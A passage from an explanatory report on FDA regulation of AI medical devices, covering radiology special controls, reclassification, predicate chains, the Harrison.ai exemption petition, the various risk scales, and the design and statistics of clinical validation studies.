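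The FDA wrote its answer to those risks into section 892.2080 as special controls. To sell a product of this type, a company must:

- describe the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs, limitations and effect on patient care
- specify its test protocols and datasets in advance
- show that the software provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time to review, and include enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each
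- test how the software performs on its own
- document the software, including a hazard analysis and pass/fail criteria
- provide labelling that covers the intended patients and users, user training, compatible scanners, operating instructions, situations in which the software may fail, and the test results with their statistical uncertainty

Section 892.2080 sets no minimum sensitivity or time saving, so reviewers must judge whether a device performs well enough, partly by comparing it with the predicate.

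Later products still need their own tests. The maker of a similar stroke product tested it on 400 scans, 217 of them with a blockage, and reported 89.4% sensitivity and 87.4% specificity, according to Innolitics' *StrokeSENS LVO*. Those figures are close to Viz.ai's, but the companies used different scans, so the figures can't show which product is better.

### Moving a device type to a lower class

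On 22 January 2020, the day it published the Viz.ai order, the FDA also moved a group of existing products from Class III to Class II. *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) covers software that marks possible breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on chest X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays. Makers of new products in this group previously needed a PMA but can now use 510(k) if they meet the special controls, which include showing that doctors read images better with the software.

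The FDA had regulated these products for nearly 20 years and had never required a study after release. It had received no adverse event reports about them in the previous ten years, and the only recall was for a product that a company had distributed without approval. It had also found that their safety record resembled that of similar detection software already in Class II, according to RAPS's *FDA classifies three radiology devices*.

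One commenter supported the change but asked for three more special controls: data collection after release when necessary, periodic retraining for doctors, and quality assurance to check that the software kept working as expected. The FDA refused all three, saying that the existing controls were sufficient and that it could still order surveillance of a Class II device under a separate power.

The lack of adverse event reports is weak evidence that this kind of software is safe. A pump that stops produces an obvious incident, but when a detection program fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist also misses it, perhaps nobody will connect the later diagnosis with the software. The comparison with existing Class II products has the same weakness if it relies on such reports. The requirement to show that doctors perform better with the software is a stronger safeguard, because each company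 must measure errors before sale.

The change also allowed older PMA products to serve as predicates. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced all six detection-only products in their sample to RapidScreen RS-2000, which originally had a PMA. The reclassification may explain why *Benefit-Risk Reporting* lists all 691 of its devices as Class II even though three had PMAs.

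### Chains of predicates

Critics object that a series of acceptable comparisons can end with a product far removed from the original evidence. In a hypothetical chain, if the first product finds 90% of tumours and the FDA accepts each new product that comes within two percentage points of its predicate, the fifth successor could find only 80%. The clinical task can also shift along a chain, so that evidence about one disease ends up supporting a product for another.

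Researchers have documented shifts in task among AI devices, but the studies cited here don't measure whether accuracy falls along a chain of predicates. Youssef and colleagues traced the predicates of 98 radiology products that the FDA had cleared by October 2023. All 67 triage products led back to Viz.ai, and the researchers found no mismatch in function. But only 31 of these products concerned the brain, so the researchers evidently treated triage itself as the function, whatever the disease.

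The other chains varied more. Twenty-five products for diagnosis, or for both detection and diagnosis, traced back to QuantX, which assesses breast lesions, or OsteoDetect, which finds bone fractures. OsteoDetect was the predicate for the breast cancer program Transpara, which was the predicate for eight later breast products. A program for detecting a collapsed lung had a fracture program as its predicate, and one for coronary artery disease had a breast ultrasound program.

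Some of these jumps are easier to defend than they look. Section 892.2090 covers software for a "fracture, lesions, or other disease-specific findings", a type the FDA defined broadly enough to include both OsteoDetect and Transpara. The heart program's descent from QuantX is harder to defend, because QuantX's type covers lesions suspicious for cancer and coronary artery disease is not a cancer.

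Many AI products also have predicates that contain no AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 had non-AI predicates in the first generation. It also found that tasks often changed between predicate and device in radiology, though few recalls might have involved the AI. The proportion of non-AI predicates was much the same in 2024. Almarie and colleagues identified 141 different predicates, 50 of which were not on the FDA's AI list. The predicates were mostly recent, with a median age of 2.2 years, but 137 had themselves been cleared through 510(k).

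The usual reply is that special controls apply to every product of a type, however long its chain of predicates. Under section 892.2090, the maker of a breast cancer program must test it on suitable breast images and show that doctors perform better with it. OsteoDetect's results on fractures can't meet that requirement, so the new company must supply its own evidence about breast cancer even though the predicate gives its product a legal category.

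This answer works well for the four types in the table above but much less well for image management and processing software, which falls under section 892.2050. Its special controls are voluntary technical standards for image files and display, with no test of clinical performance. This is also the larger group. Youssef and colleagues found 298 radiology products on the FDA's list in October 2023 and excluded 200 from their tracing because they were of this type. FDA reviewers can still ask for performance data to establish equivalence, but the regulation does not specify what those data should show.

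### The petition to skip repeat reviews

In October 2025 the AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some products in those four types from 510(k) review. A similar government proposal in January 2021 would have lifted review from many kinds of device, including AI imaging software, but the incoming administration halted it, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

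Harrison.ai's version was narrower. According to the American College of Radiology's comments to the agency (ACR (2026)), a company would need at least one earlier clearance for detection, diagnosis or triage software. To skip review of a triage product, it would need an earlier triage clearance. Exempt products would still have to meet the existing special controls and some new ones. For instance, the company would need a plan for monitoring performance after release and could supply the software only to sites that trained their users.

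In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that US rules keep useful products from patients. It says that AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks and that the country could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. The company wants to sell software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once. Its nine FDA clearances cover 13 uses, so reaching 100 at that rate would take dozens more submissions.

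The Radiological Society of North America opposed the exemption outright. In its comments, RSNA (2026) argued that success with one product is weak evidence of success with the next, because a mammogram and a brain scan differ in their physics, patients and typical image faults. It also warned that AI failures in radiology may go unnoticed, appearing as missed findings or delayed diagnoses rather than obvious malfunctions.

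The American College of Radiology set conditions for an exemption rather than rejecting it entirely. One was participation in an independent national registry that would compare performance between sites. Its members worried that responsibility for checking products would pass to hospitals and clinics, which receive no dedicated payment for it. Small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. An exemption would also end the 510(k) summaries for these products, which are the main public source of information about their performance.

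The FDA denied the petition in a letter of 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency said holding a clearance does not prove that a company is proficient in developing the cleared device, let alone future ones. The agency had looked at every 510(k) cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put each one on hold during review. The reasons in each case included problems with the test methods or results, even though many of the companies already had an authorised product of this kind.

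Harrison.ai takes the same figure as a sign that the FDA expects the wrong evidence. A rate of 100% could mean that companies are submitting poor studies, or that the FDA is asking for things even experienced applicants cannot predict. The figure shows that clearance in this category is not a formality. It also gives little support to the petition's central assumption that a company learns from one clearance how to test its next product.

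The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software unsafe. The FDA replied that radiologists often cannot know at the time whether the software's answer is right. After a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one. The objection is convincing, and it applies equally to the clean adverse event record that the FDA cited for the 2020 reclassification.

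The FDA suggested that companies could achieve some of the petition's aims with predetermined change control plans, which let them make changes that the agency has authorised in advance. Harrison.ai replied that these plans do not change the evidence requirements. It would prefer the FDA to accept standalone tests of the software as the main evidence, instead of studies in which several doctors read many scans with and without the software. The American College of Radiology partly agreed, saying that such reader studies may matter less if the only users are doctors qualified to interpret the images themselves.

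Harrison.ai argues that doctors routinely check the software's output. A test of the software alone can't show whether doctors catch its mistakes or adopt them. Reader studies are slow and expensive, but they measure this directly, and for three of the four types, the special controls require a company to prove that the software improves doctors' reading.

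## Other risk scales the FDA uses

Almost every AI device on the FDA's list is in Class II, so the legal class does little to distinguish fairly harmless products from dangerous ones. Three other scales make finer distinctions. An international scheme ranks software by how much depends on its output. The FDA's documentation levels determine how much of the engineering record a company submits. ISO 14971, a risk-management standard, helps the company decide which hazards to reduce. These scales are easy to confuse with the legal classes because they use some of the same words and numerals, but none changes a device's class or route to market.

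### The international categories

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose definition of SaMD the FDA uses, published *Software as a Medical Device*, a framework for comparing such software. An FDA official led the working group, according to National Law Review. The framework categorizes software by the patient's condition and what the user will do with the output, both as the maker describes them.

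A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary procedures such as biopsies, or if timely treatment matters for preventing irreversible damage but is not normally urgent. It is non-serious if accuracy is important but not vital for preventing lasting harm.

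The output "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on it immediately or soon. It "drives clinical management" if it guides the next test or treatment, including by triaging patients or aiding diagnosis. It "informs clinical management" if it offers options or background and won't trigger action in the near term. Category IV has the highest impact.

| Role of the output | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
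|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

In the forum's examples, software that calculates a person's risk of disease is in category I for migraine in healthy people, II for stroke or heart disease, and III for colorectal cancer in a high-risk population. The category depends just as much on how the maker describes the output. Software that diagnoses a skin lesion as malignant or benign is in category IV, but software that supplies pictures and growth measurements to supplement a clinician's diagnosis is in III.

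If a maker lists several conditions for its software, the highest of their categories applies. Software for a serious condition is treated as software for a critical one if lay people use it without specialist support. The strength of the evidence and the transparency of the inputs don't affect the category.

The forum states that its framework "is not a regulatory classification", so the categories do not set a product's legal class. Category III is not the same as Class III, and a category IV product can be in Class II. The FDA presents the four categories on its page *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, and its 2017 guidance on clinical evaluation builds on them, so they can inform how a company thinks about clinical evidence. That guidance began as a forum document, and Citeline's *Next Step In Global Convergence* described the draft as the FDA's first attempt to adopt one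 in full.

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) leaves the four categories in place. It extends beyond SaMD to software inside hardware devices, and it focuses on describing a product properly before ranking it. The description should cover the medical problem, the context of use, what the software does and how it will change. Two otherwise identical products count as distinct devices if their contexts of use differ.

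The newer document also gives more attention to harm caused by information. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) explained in its account of the draft that a software error can harm patients indirectly, because a user who receives incorrect information may take the wrong next step. According to RAPS (2025), the final version added a reminder to reassess risk whenever the software changes, which is particularly relevant to AI products whose makers retrain them.

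### Basic and Enhanced documentation

The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) sets out two documentation levels. The FDA recommends the Enhanced level if a failure or flaw in any of the device's software functions could expose a patient, a user or anyone else nearby to a probable risk of death or serious injury, and the Basic level otherwise. "Probable" excludes purely hypothetical risks, and "serious injury" includes permanent damage and any injury that needs treatment to prevent it.

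The company should assess the risk before counting any safeguards, and should include foreseeable misuse and weak cybersecurity. An on-screen warning therefore can't bring a product down to the Basic level, but a narrower intended use can, because the FDA assesses risk in the context of that use. In one of its examples, the FDA puts a phone program that tracks eye movements to help assess concussion at the Basic level, partly because the maker does not intend it as a standalone diagnostic.

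Both levels call for a risk management file, a software description, a list of requirements, architecture diagrams, a version history, a list of unresolved defects and a justification of the chosen level. The levels differ in three other areas.

| Subject | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed software design | Company keeps it on file | Company submits it |
| Development and maintenance | Summary of plans and activities | Summary, plus complete configuration management and maintenance plans |
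| Software testing | Summary of all testing, with the protocol and report for the whole system | The same, plus protocols and reports for individual units and for how they work together |

At both the Basic and Enhanced levels, the FDA asks AI developers which methods they used, where the training data came from, what they did about bias and how users will learn about the model's limitations. The guidance does not cover clinical testing, so a product at the Basic level may still need a clinical study, and Enhanced documentation would not show that a model works on patients.

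The two levels replaced a 2005 scale that rated software's "level of concern" as minor, moderate or major. Major meant a failure could cause death or serious injury, moderate meant it could cause minor injury, and minor meant injury was unlikely. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues a Draft Guidance for Content of Premarket Submissions* reports that the 2021 draft of the new guidance used four risk-based factors to choose between Basic and Enhanced. Commenters wanted more flexibility and more examples. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), a webinar transcript, officials said they had simplified the test and increased the number of examples from five to 27.

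Two of these examples are Class III products at the Basic level. One is an implanted sensor that measures pressure in the artery to the lungs. Its serious risks come from the implant and the procedure to insert it, not from the software that reads the sensor. The other is a test for human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. Doctors can consider alternative tests and other clinical information alongside the result. The FDA generally recommends Enhanced documentation for Class III devices but accepts Basic if the company gives a detailed reason.

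### Risk management under ISO 14971

ISO 14971 is an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that companies using the standard evaluate both the probability and the severity of harm. The FDA recommends that companies consult it when they prepare their risk management file. The standard is voluntary, but the special controls for some device types, including stroke alerts and AI eye tests, legally require a hazard analysis.

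The company first writes down how much risk it will accept. It then traces how a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, could lead to an injury. With an insulin calculator, for instance, a user might enter a meal in the wrong units, the program might accept the entry and suggest too large a dose, and the patient might inject it and lose consciousness. The company estimates the risk of each sequence and compares it with the limits it set.

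If the risk is too high, the company should first try to remove it through design, for example by allowing only one unit. Protective measures, such as blocking implausible doses, come second, and warnings and training come last. The company then checks that each measure works and creates no new hazard. If an unacceptable risk remains and the company can't reduce it further, it has to show that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. The file should also explain how the company will collect information after release.

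The probability of a software failure is hard to estimate because a programming error may stay hidden until an unusual input triggers it. Suppose a company estimates that its calculator will suggest a dangerous dose once in a million uses, and that one such dose in 20 will cause serious harm. The estimated risk is then one in 20 million per use, but that figure depends almost entirely on a guess about undiscovered bugs. The FDA advises companies to set the probability of the software failure to 1 where a worst-case assumption is appropriate. The estimated risk then becomes one in 20, and the company has to concentrate on what happens after the failure.

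A trained model also makes mistakes when it is working as designed, and the company can measure how often. In its main test, Viz.ai's stroke software missed about 12 of every 100 blockages. A risk analysis that treated a missed blockage as a rare malfunction would badly underestimate how often misses happen.

Under ISO 14971, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies can therefore judge the same hazard differently, so outsiders cannot compare risk ratings between products. FDA reviewers can, however, question a company's reasoning.

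### Three devices on every scale

The table below compares three products. ContaCT is Viz.ai's stroke alert. IDx-DR analyses retinal photographs taken in primary care and reports whether a person with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy, which can cause vision loss. No eye specialist needs to read the photographs. The InPen Dose Calculator suggests insulin doses using settings that a health professional programs.

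The legal classes and the 2005 levels come from FDA records, including those reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* and *InPen Dose Calculator*. "Likely" marks a rating inferred from the published criteria or the FDA's examples. The ISO 14971 rows are illustrations.

| Scale | Stroke alert (ContaCT) | Eye test (IDx-DR) | Insulin calculator (InPen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US legal class | II | II | II |
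| International category | Likely III | Likely III, arguably IV | Likely II, or III if patients use it without specialist support |
| 2005 level of concern | Moderate | Major | Major for a related product, DreaMed Advisor Pro |
| 2023 documentation level | Likely Enhanced, but open to argument | Likely Enhanced | Likely Enhanced |
| ISO 14971: serious harm | Death or disability after late treatment | Loss of sight after a missed diagnosis | Dangerously low blood sugar after an overdose |
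| ISO 14971: what affects its probability | Whether doctors promptly read scans without an alert | Whether the patient has another eye examination in time | Whether the user notices a wrong dose |

All three products are in Class II, partly because the class depends on whether the FDA knows enough to write special controls, and partly for historical reasons. The FDA's *TPLC* database puts drug dose calculators, including InPen, under a regulation for devices that calculate normal lung function. A newer regulation covers insulin calculators that use continuous glucose readings, according to the FDA's *Product Classification* database. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows that DreaMed's product, which advises health professionals on insulin treatment, falls under both. Neither regulation's heading indicates much about how dangerous a wrong dose would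 be.

The insulin calculator probably needs Enhanced documentation despite its low international category. The forum puts a very similar calculator in category II because it aids treatment of a condition that is not normally urgent. Diabetes may progress slowly, but an insulin overdose can kill within hours. The international categories are based on the disease and the role of the software's advice, so they can understate the harm that bad advice itself causes. The documentation test accounts for that harm directly because it is based on what could happen if the software fails.

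ContaCT and IDx-DR received De Novo classification within two months of each other in 2018, but ContaCT had a moderate level of concern, according to the decision summary from Innolitics, and IDx-DR had a major one. This is plausibly because a radiologist still reads the scan if ContaCT misses a blockage, while a patient whom IDx-DR wrongly clears may go home without a specialist having seen the photographs.

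The 2023 guidance makes the lower rating for stroke alerts harder to defend. In one of its examples, the FDA rates a sepsis alarm in critical care as Enhanced because a missed alarm could lead to death or serious injury, even though staff are already monitoring the patient. A missed stroke could do the same if doctors had come to rely on the alert. FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, reminded them what this kind of software is for. After that letter, a company would have difficulty calling misuse unforeseeable. Viz.ai could still reply that a radiologist's full reading of every scan is a stronger safeguard than general monitoring on a ward.

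The forum's stroke example is in category IV, one category above where ContaCT probably belongs. The program in that example analyses images so that doctors can choose a treatment, whereas ContaCT only alerts a specialist to look at them. This difference may be smaller in practice in a busy hospital if the specialist starts preparing for treatment as soon as the alert arrives.

### The case for a single scale

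A single scale would be easier to understand. "III" can currently mean either the highest legal class or the second-highest international category, and a company has to assess similar facts several times. Hospitals would also benefit from one public rating of how much harm a product's mistakes could do.

But none of the existing scales could replace the others. If documentation followed legal class, the makers of ContaCT, IDx-DR and InPen would all submit the same amount of it, while the maker of the papillomavirus test would have to submit extra design documents for software that the FDA does not expect to cause serious injury. If legal class followed the international categories, an insulin calculator would rank below a sound therapy program for tinnitus, which the forum puts in category III. Congress would also have to amend the statutory test for each class.

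A new scale could combine all of these factors, but the final rating would not show which factor had determined it. Two products with the same high rating can need different validation. An insulin calculator needs tests of its dose limits, while an eye test needs evidence that it rarely misses disease.

It would be better to share the underlying analysis, so that a company describes once who uses the software, where they use it, how it can fail and what would happen next, and then uses that description for each scale. The forum's 2025 document supports this approach by treating the description of risk as an input to whatever classification a country uses. The FDA could also publish each product's documentation level and the reason for it in a standard place, which would give hospitals some of the information that the legal class leaves out. Unless the scales are linked in these ways, the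 two-axis risk grid that the agency proposed for generative AI in August 2026 could become a fifth scale for companies to reconcile with the others.

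## What a validation study must show

A device's class and risk category influence how much evidence its maker needs, but not what makes that evidence convincing. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum addressed the latter for SaMD in a 2017 document, which the FDA adopted as guidance on 8 December that year. The forum held that the clinical evaluation of every SaMD product needs three parts: valid clinical association, analytical validation and clinical validation.

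The FDA withdrew the guidance on 7 January 2026, according to *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), a review of that month's changes by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. McCarty (2026) wrote in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* that the move seemed to fit the agency's recent relaxation of digital health regulation. The withdrawal probably made little practical difference, because the FDA had stated in the preface that the guidance did not change what it expected in submissions. IMDRF still lists its own version as final, and the three parts remain a useful way to find gaps in a company's evidence.

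### The three parts of clinical evaluation

Suppose a company sells software that looks for abnormally thick heart muscle in a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) includes a hypothetical product of this kind.

A valid clinical association is a well-founded connection between the software's output and the condition. Here the company has to show that certain ECG patterns are associated with thick heart muscle. If doctors already accept the connection, the company can cite published studies or professional guidelines. A new connection may need new evidence, such as an analysis of existing patient data or a clinical trial. The forum's example of a new connection comes from software that combines mood or pollen count with measurements such as gait and blood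 pressure to detect early signs of declining health.

Analytical validation shows that the software processes its input correctly and produces accurate, reliable and precise output. The ECG company might check that the program gives the same score each time it receives the same recording, and that it handles recordings from every compatible machine. A program could pass these checks even if its score were unrelated to heart muscle.

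Clinical validation shows that the software's output serves its purpose in the intended patients and in the context of their care. The company might compare the output with echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) in patients like those who would get the test. Good results in healthy 25-year-olds would be poor evidence for a product whose typical patient is 65 and has high blood pressure. The company could also rely on earlier studies of the same intended use, or of a different use if it can justify the extrapolation.

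With AI, the same evidence tends to support both clinical association and clinical validation. A conventional program usually starts from a connection that doctors already know about, but a trained model's connection comes from its data, and the developer may not know what it is. The main evidence that the connection is real is the model's performance on new patients, so the strength of that evidence depends heavily on how the company chose them.

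The 2017 document is vague about how much benefit clinical validation should show. The forum defined a clinically meaningful result as a positive impact on the health of a person or population. But it accepted diagnosis as a relevant outcome and listed sensitivity and specificity among the suitable measures. A company could therefore follow the document without showing that any patient became healthier.

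The forum also recommended that someone who had no significant role in developing the software should review the evidence, especially for products in its categories III and IV. The reviewer could be a regulator, a journal's editorial board or even uninvolved staff at the same company.

### What each kind of test can answer

| Test | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software verification | Does the software meet its specification? | Whether the specification suits patients and users |
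| Test of the algorithm alone | How well does the output match the reference standard? | What clinicians do with the output |
| Reader study | Do clinicians perform better with the software than without it? | Whether they do so in ordinary work, and whether patients benefit |
| Prospective study in care | What happens when staff use the software on new patients? | Whether the software caused any improvement, unless there is a suitable comparison group |

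If the specification requires the ECG program to reject recordings shorter than ten seconds, an engineer can verify this with a nine-second recording. But the program can pass verification and still miss many patients it should flag if the specification sets a poor cut-off.

FDA quality regulations have long required the makers of many devices to validate them by confirming that each device meets users' needs and its intended uses, including through testing under actual or simulated conditions of use. A rule effective 2 February 2026 replaces most of that text with an international quality standard, ISO 13485, which the FDA considers substantially similar. Neither version requires a particular type of clinical study.

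Testing the algorithm alone is relatively cheap because a company can run it on stored records. The company in the FDA's fictional example uses the records of 25,000 patients from five US health systems, enough to measure overall accuracy precisely.

The FDA says reader studies are typically the main evidence for AI that helps doctors interpret medical images. Suppose doctors find 80 of 100 cancers unaided and the software finds 85 by itself. Together they might find 93 if they miss different cancers, or only 82 if the doctors dismiss most of the software's additional findings. The two separate scores aren't enough to predict the combined result. A reader study also has to count false alarms, since doctors could find more cancers just by calling more patients back for further tests.

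Reader studies are artificial. The clinicians know they are being scored, their answers usually don't affect patients, and the cases often include far more disease than they see in routine practice. They may be more alert than usual, or quicker to suspect disease.

A prospective study in clinical care follows new patients while staff use the software. It can reveal problems that may not show up in stored records, such as poor recordings, late alerts and staff who have stopped looking at the alerts. But if patients recover faster after a hospital introduces the software, the reason could be a new drug or extra nurses. A randomised trial assigns patients or hospitals by chance to care with or without the software, so that its effect can be separated from those of other changes. But such trials are slow and expensive, and the company may have replaced the tested version by the time they end.

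The FDA's draft allows for all of these, from laboratory tests to studies of patients' outcomes, and the choice depends on the software's intended use. The algorithm's accuracy on its own matters most for software that works with little human involvement, while the joint performance of clinician and software matters more for a tool that assists the clinician.

### The status of the 2025 draft guidance

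The FDA issued the draft on 7 January 2025 and asked for comments by 7 April. The draft is the agency's most detailed account of the evidence it wants for AI devices in general. Two major trade associations argued that it was at least somewhat redundant with existing guidance (McCarty, 2025, *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*).

The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the final version on the B-list, for documents that the device centre intends to publish "as resources permit". On 2 October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

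The recommendations below are therefore still proposals, although the FDA based them on its experience of reviewing AI devices.

### Test data and the reference standard

The FDA wants companies to describe both their training data and their test data, including the source, sites, dates, patients, equipment and known limitations. One reason is that a model can learn from accidental features. If dermatologists tend to photograph melanomas next to a ruler, the model may learn to associate rulers with melanoma, and test photographs taken the same way would not reveal the error.

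Companies should keep test data away from the model's developers and generally collect it at different clinical sites from the training data. Randomly dividing one hospital's records keeps the patients separate, but both sets still reflect the same scanners and working habits. The FDA's own example is unclear on this point because the fictional company trains its model on records from hospitals A and B, then tests it at sites A to E.

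Companies should also write the study protocol and analysis plan in advance and not adjust the model based on the test results. A company that tries ten versions on the same test data and submits the best one has used those data for tuning, so its reported accuracy will probably be too high.

The way a company cleans its data can also make the software look more accurate than it is. The company may remove bad records from the training data, but it should process the test data only as the finished product would. The FDA describes two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease. One rejects more photographs as poor quality and appears more accurate, because many of the rejected photographs are actually difficult cases. Suppose this app rejects photographs from 20 of 100 people with the disease and detects 72 of the other 80. Its maker could report a sensitivity of 90%, but the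 figure is 72% if the rejected cases count as misses. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and calculating this worst-case sensitivity.

Companies should explain how they established the reference standard, how uncertain it is, and how they handled missing or unclear results. If clinicians supplied the answers, the FDA also wants to know how many there were, their qualifications, what information they saw, how often they disagreed, and how the company settled disagreements. A score of 95% against one expert's opinion is hard to interpret if a second expert would have agreed with the first only 85% of the time.

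Requiring a good reference standard can also bias which patients are studied. The ECG example includes only people who had an echocardiogram within 30 days, and 20% of them had the disease. The FDA assumes the same share of the intended patients have it. But the software is for screening in places that may lack heart imaging, where the disease could be much rarer. At 2% prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would fall from 55% to about 9%.

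The FDA considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate", though as an example rather than a minimum. AI devices may also need a higher proportion of US data than other devices, because a model can be sensitive to differences in patients and medical practice between countries.

### Margins of error and subgroups

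If software detects 174 of 200 patients with a disease, its measured sensitivity is 87%. Another 200 patients would probably give a slightly different figure. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. A simple formula for the margin on each side is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of patients with the disease. If the software detects the disease in 174 of 200 patients who have it, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 200), or about 5 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 82% to 92%. Adding healthy participants doesn't narrow this interval, so a study of 10,000 people has the same margin for sensitivity as a study of 400 if 200 people in each have the disease.

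The FDA recommends judging success by the confidence interval and not by the measured figure alone. This software scored 87% with a lower limit of 82%, so it would meet a goal of 80% but not one of 85%. Several scans of the same patient provide less information than the same number of scans of different patients, and a company that ignores this will report too narrow an interval.

If only 20 of the patients with the disease are over 80 years old, the margin for this subgroup is about 15 points at the same sensitivity. The formula works badly for small groups, and here it gives an impossible upper limit of 102%. A better method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of about 64% to 95% if the software detects 17 of the 20. The software could be working better in this group than in the others, or missing more than a third of cases.

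The company can report the result for these 20 patients, but it can't use it to claim that the software works equally well in people over 80. In such a small group, the lack of a statistically significant difference is very weak evidence that no difference exists. To reduce the margin of error to 5 points, the company would need about 175 people over 80 with the disease. If people over 80 make up 10% of the participants and 20% of them have the disease, the whole study would need almost 9,000 people.

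The FDA asks for that kind of statistical strength only when a company makes a specific claim about a subgroup. Otherwise the company should include "reasonable numbers" of patients from each relevant group, so that the results have some meaning. The usual groupings are sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment. This is a compromise, since few companies could afford a full-sized study of every group. But it also lets a company sell software for all adults while making no claim about the groups for which it has the least evidence.

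Even the 25,000 patients in the FDA's example are too few for some comparisons. Only 0.3% of them, or 75 people, are Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islanders. If 20% of this group have the disease, the group's sensitivity is calculated from 15 patients. The FDA gives that sensitivity as 83.6%, with placeholders where a real company would put the confidence interval. If the software detected 13 of the 15, the interval would run from about 62% to 96%.

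In the example, the software's sensitivity is 85.3% for white patients and 82.9% for Black patients, the two largest racial groups. If 20% of each group have the disease, the margin of error on this 2.4-point difference is about 3 points. The study therefore can't establish whether the software really works less well for Black patients.

Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. Even if software works equally well in ten separate groups, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten 95% confidence intervals will miss the true value. A poor result in one group could be a fluke or a real defect, and often the only way to find out is to test more patients from that group. The FDA recommends deciding before the study how to handle multiple comparisons.

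### Usability, labelling and model cards

Accurate software can still cause harm if its users misunderstand it. The FDA recommends human factors validation, a formal study of how people use the device, if using it involves a critical task. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. Companies whose devices involve no critical tasks may still choose to test usability, particularly if they rely on training or an on-screen message to control a risk.

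Such a test should show that users can find the information, understand it and apply it. The fictional ECG software, for example, can report that disease is unlikely, but a negative result should not rule out further examination of a patient at high risk. The company could show doctors a negative result along with a high-risk patient's history and see how many cancel the follow-up. The FDA also warns that tools for explaining a model's output can significantly mislead people if the company has not designed and tested them well for the intended users.

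By law, a device's labelling must give adequate directions for use. For AI devices, the FDA recommends that it also cover:

- the fact that the device uses AI, and what the AI does
- the inputs it needs and the meaning of its output
- the sources, size and patient characteristics of the training and test data
- performance, with confidence intervals and subgroup results
- known limitations, such as a rare form of the disease that few training patients had

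The FDA notes that disclosing a significant risk, including poor performance in a subgroup, may not be enough to control it. For example, a company whose software often fails in children might have to improve the software or exclude children from its intended use.

The agency also suggests a model card, a short structured summary of what the model is for, how the company developed and tested it, how well it performs and where it may fail. Companies could include the card in their labelling and in the public summary of their submission. It would help hospitals compare products more quickly, although the FDA does not require a card or set its format. A card can leave out important weaknesses. The FDA's sample card includes a warning that only 10% of participants were under 40, but no mention of how few were Pacific Islanders.

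### Why there is no single pass mark

In 1997, Congress limited how much evidence the FDA may demand by adding the least burdensome principle to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this principle, the agency should request only the information it needs for its decision and consider the least burdensome way for the company to provide it. The principle covers both 510(k) and PMA submissions, but it does not lower the legal standard a device must meet.

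If researchers can use stored X-rays to measure how often software detects fractures, for example, the FDA should not insist that they recruit new patients for that purpose. Measuring whether doctors find more fractures with the software requires a reader study. Harrison.ai's dispute with the agency over reader studies is largely about which of these two things the FDA needs to know.

A fixed sample size for all AI devices would fit badly with this principle. It would be wasteful for some products and far too small for others, because the number of patients a study needs depends on what the company is trying to prove. Suppose the true sensitivity of some software is 87% and its maker wants an 80% chance of a successful study. The maker needs about 90 patients with the disease to show that sensitivity is above 75%, about 230 to show that it is above 80%, and about 2,400 to show that it is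 above 85%.

The type of study also varies with what the software does. In the FDA's examples, software that measures something in the body may need repeated measurements to show that its results are consistent. Software that predicts the course of a disease may need data that follow patients over time.

A single accuracy threshold would have similar problems. A sensitivity of 87% might be acceptable for an alert that only changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans, but dangerous for a test that decides who goes home without seeing a specialist. Specificity matters more when a false alarm leads to surgery than when it leads to a second look at a scan. Any threshold would also depend on how well doctors do without the software. Software that finds 80% of cases could be valuable if doctors currently find 60%, and harmful if it replaces doctors who find 95%.

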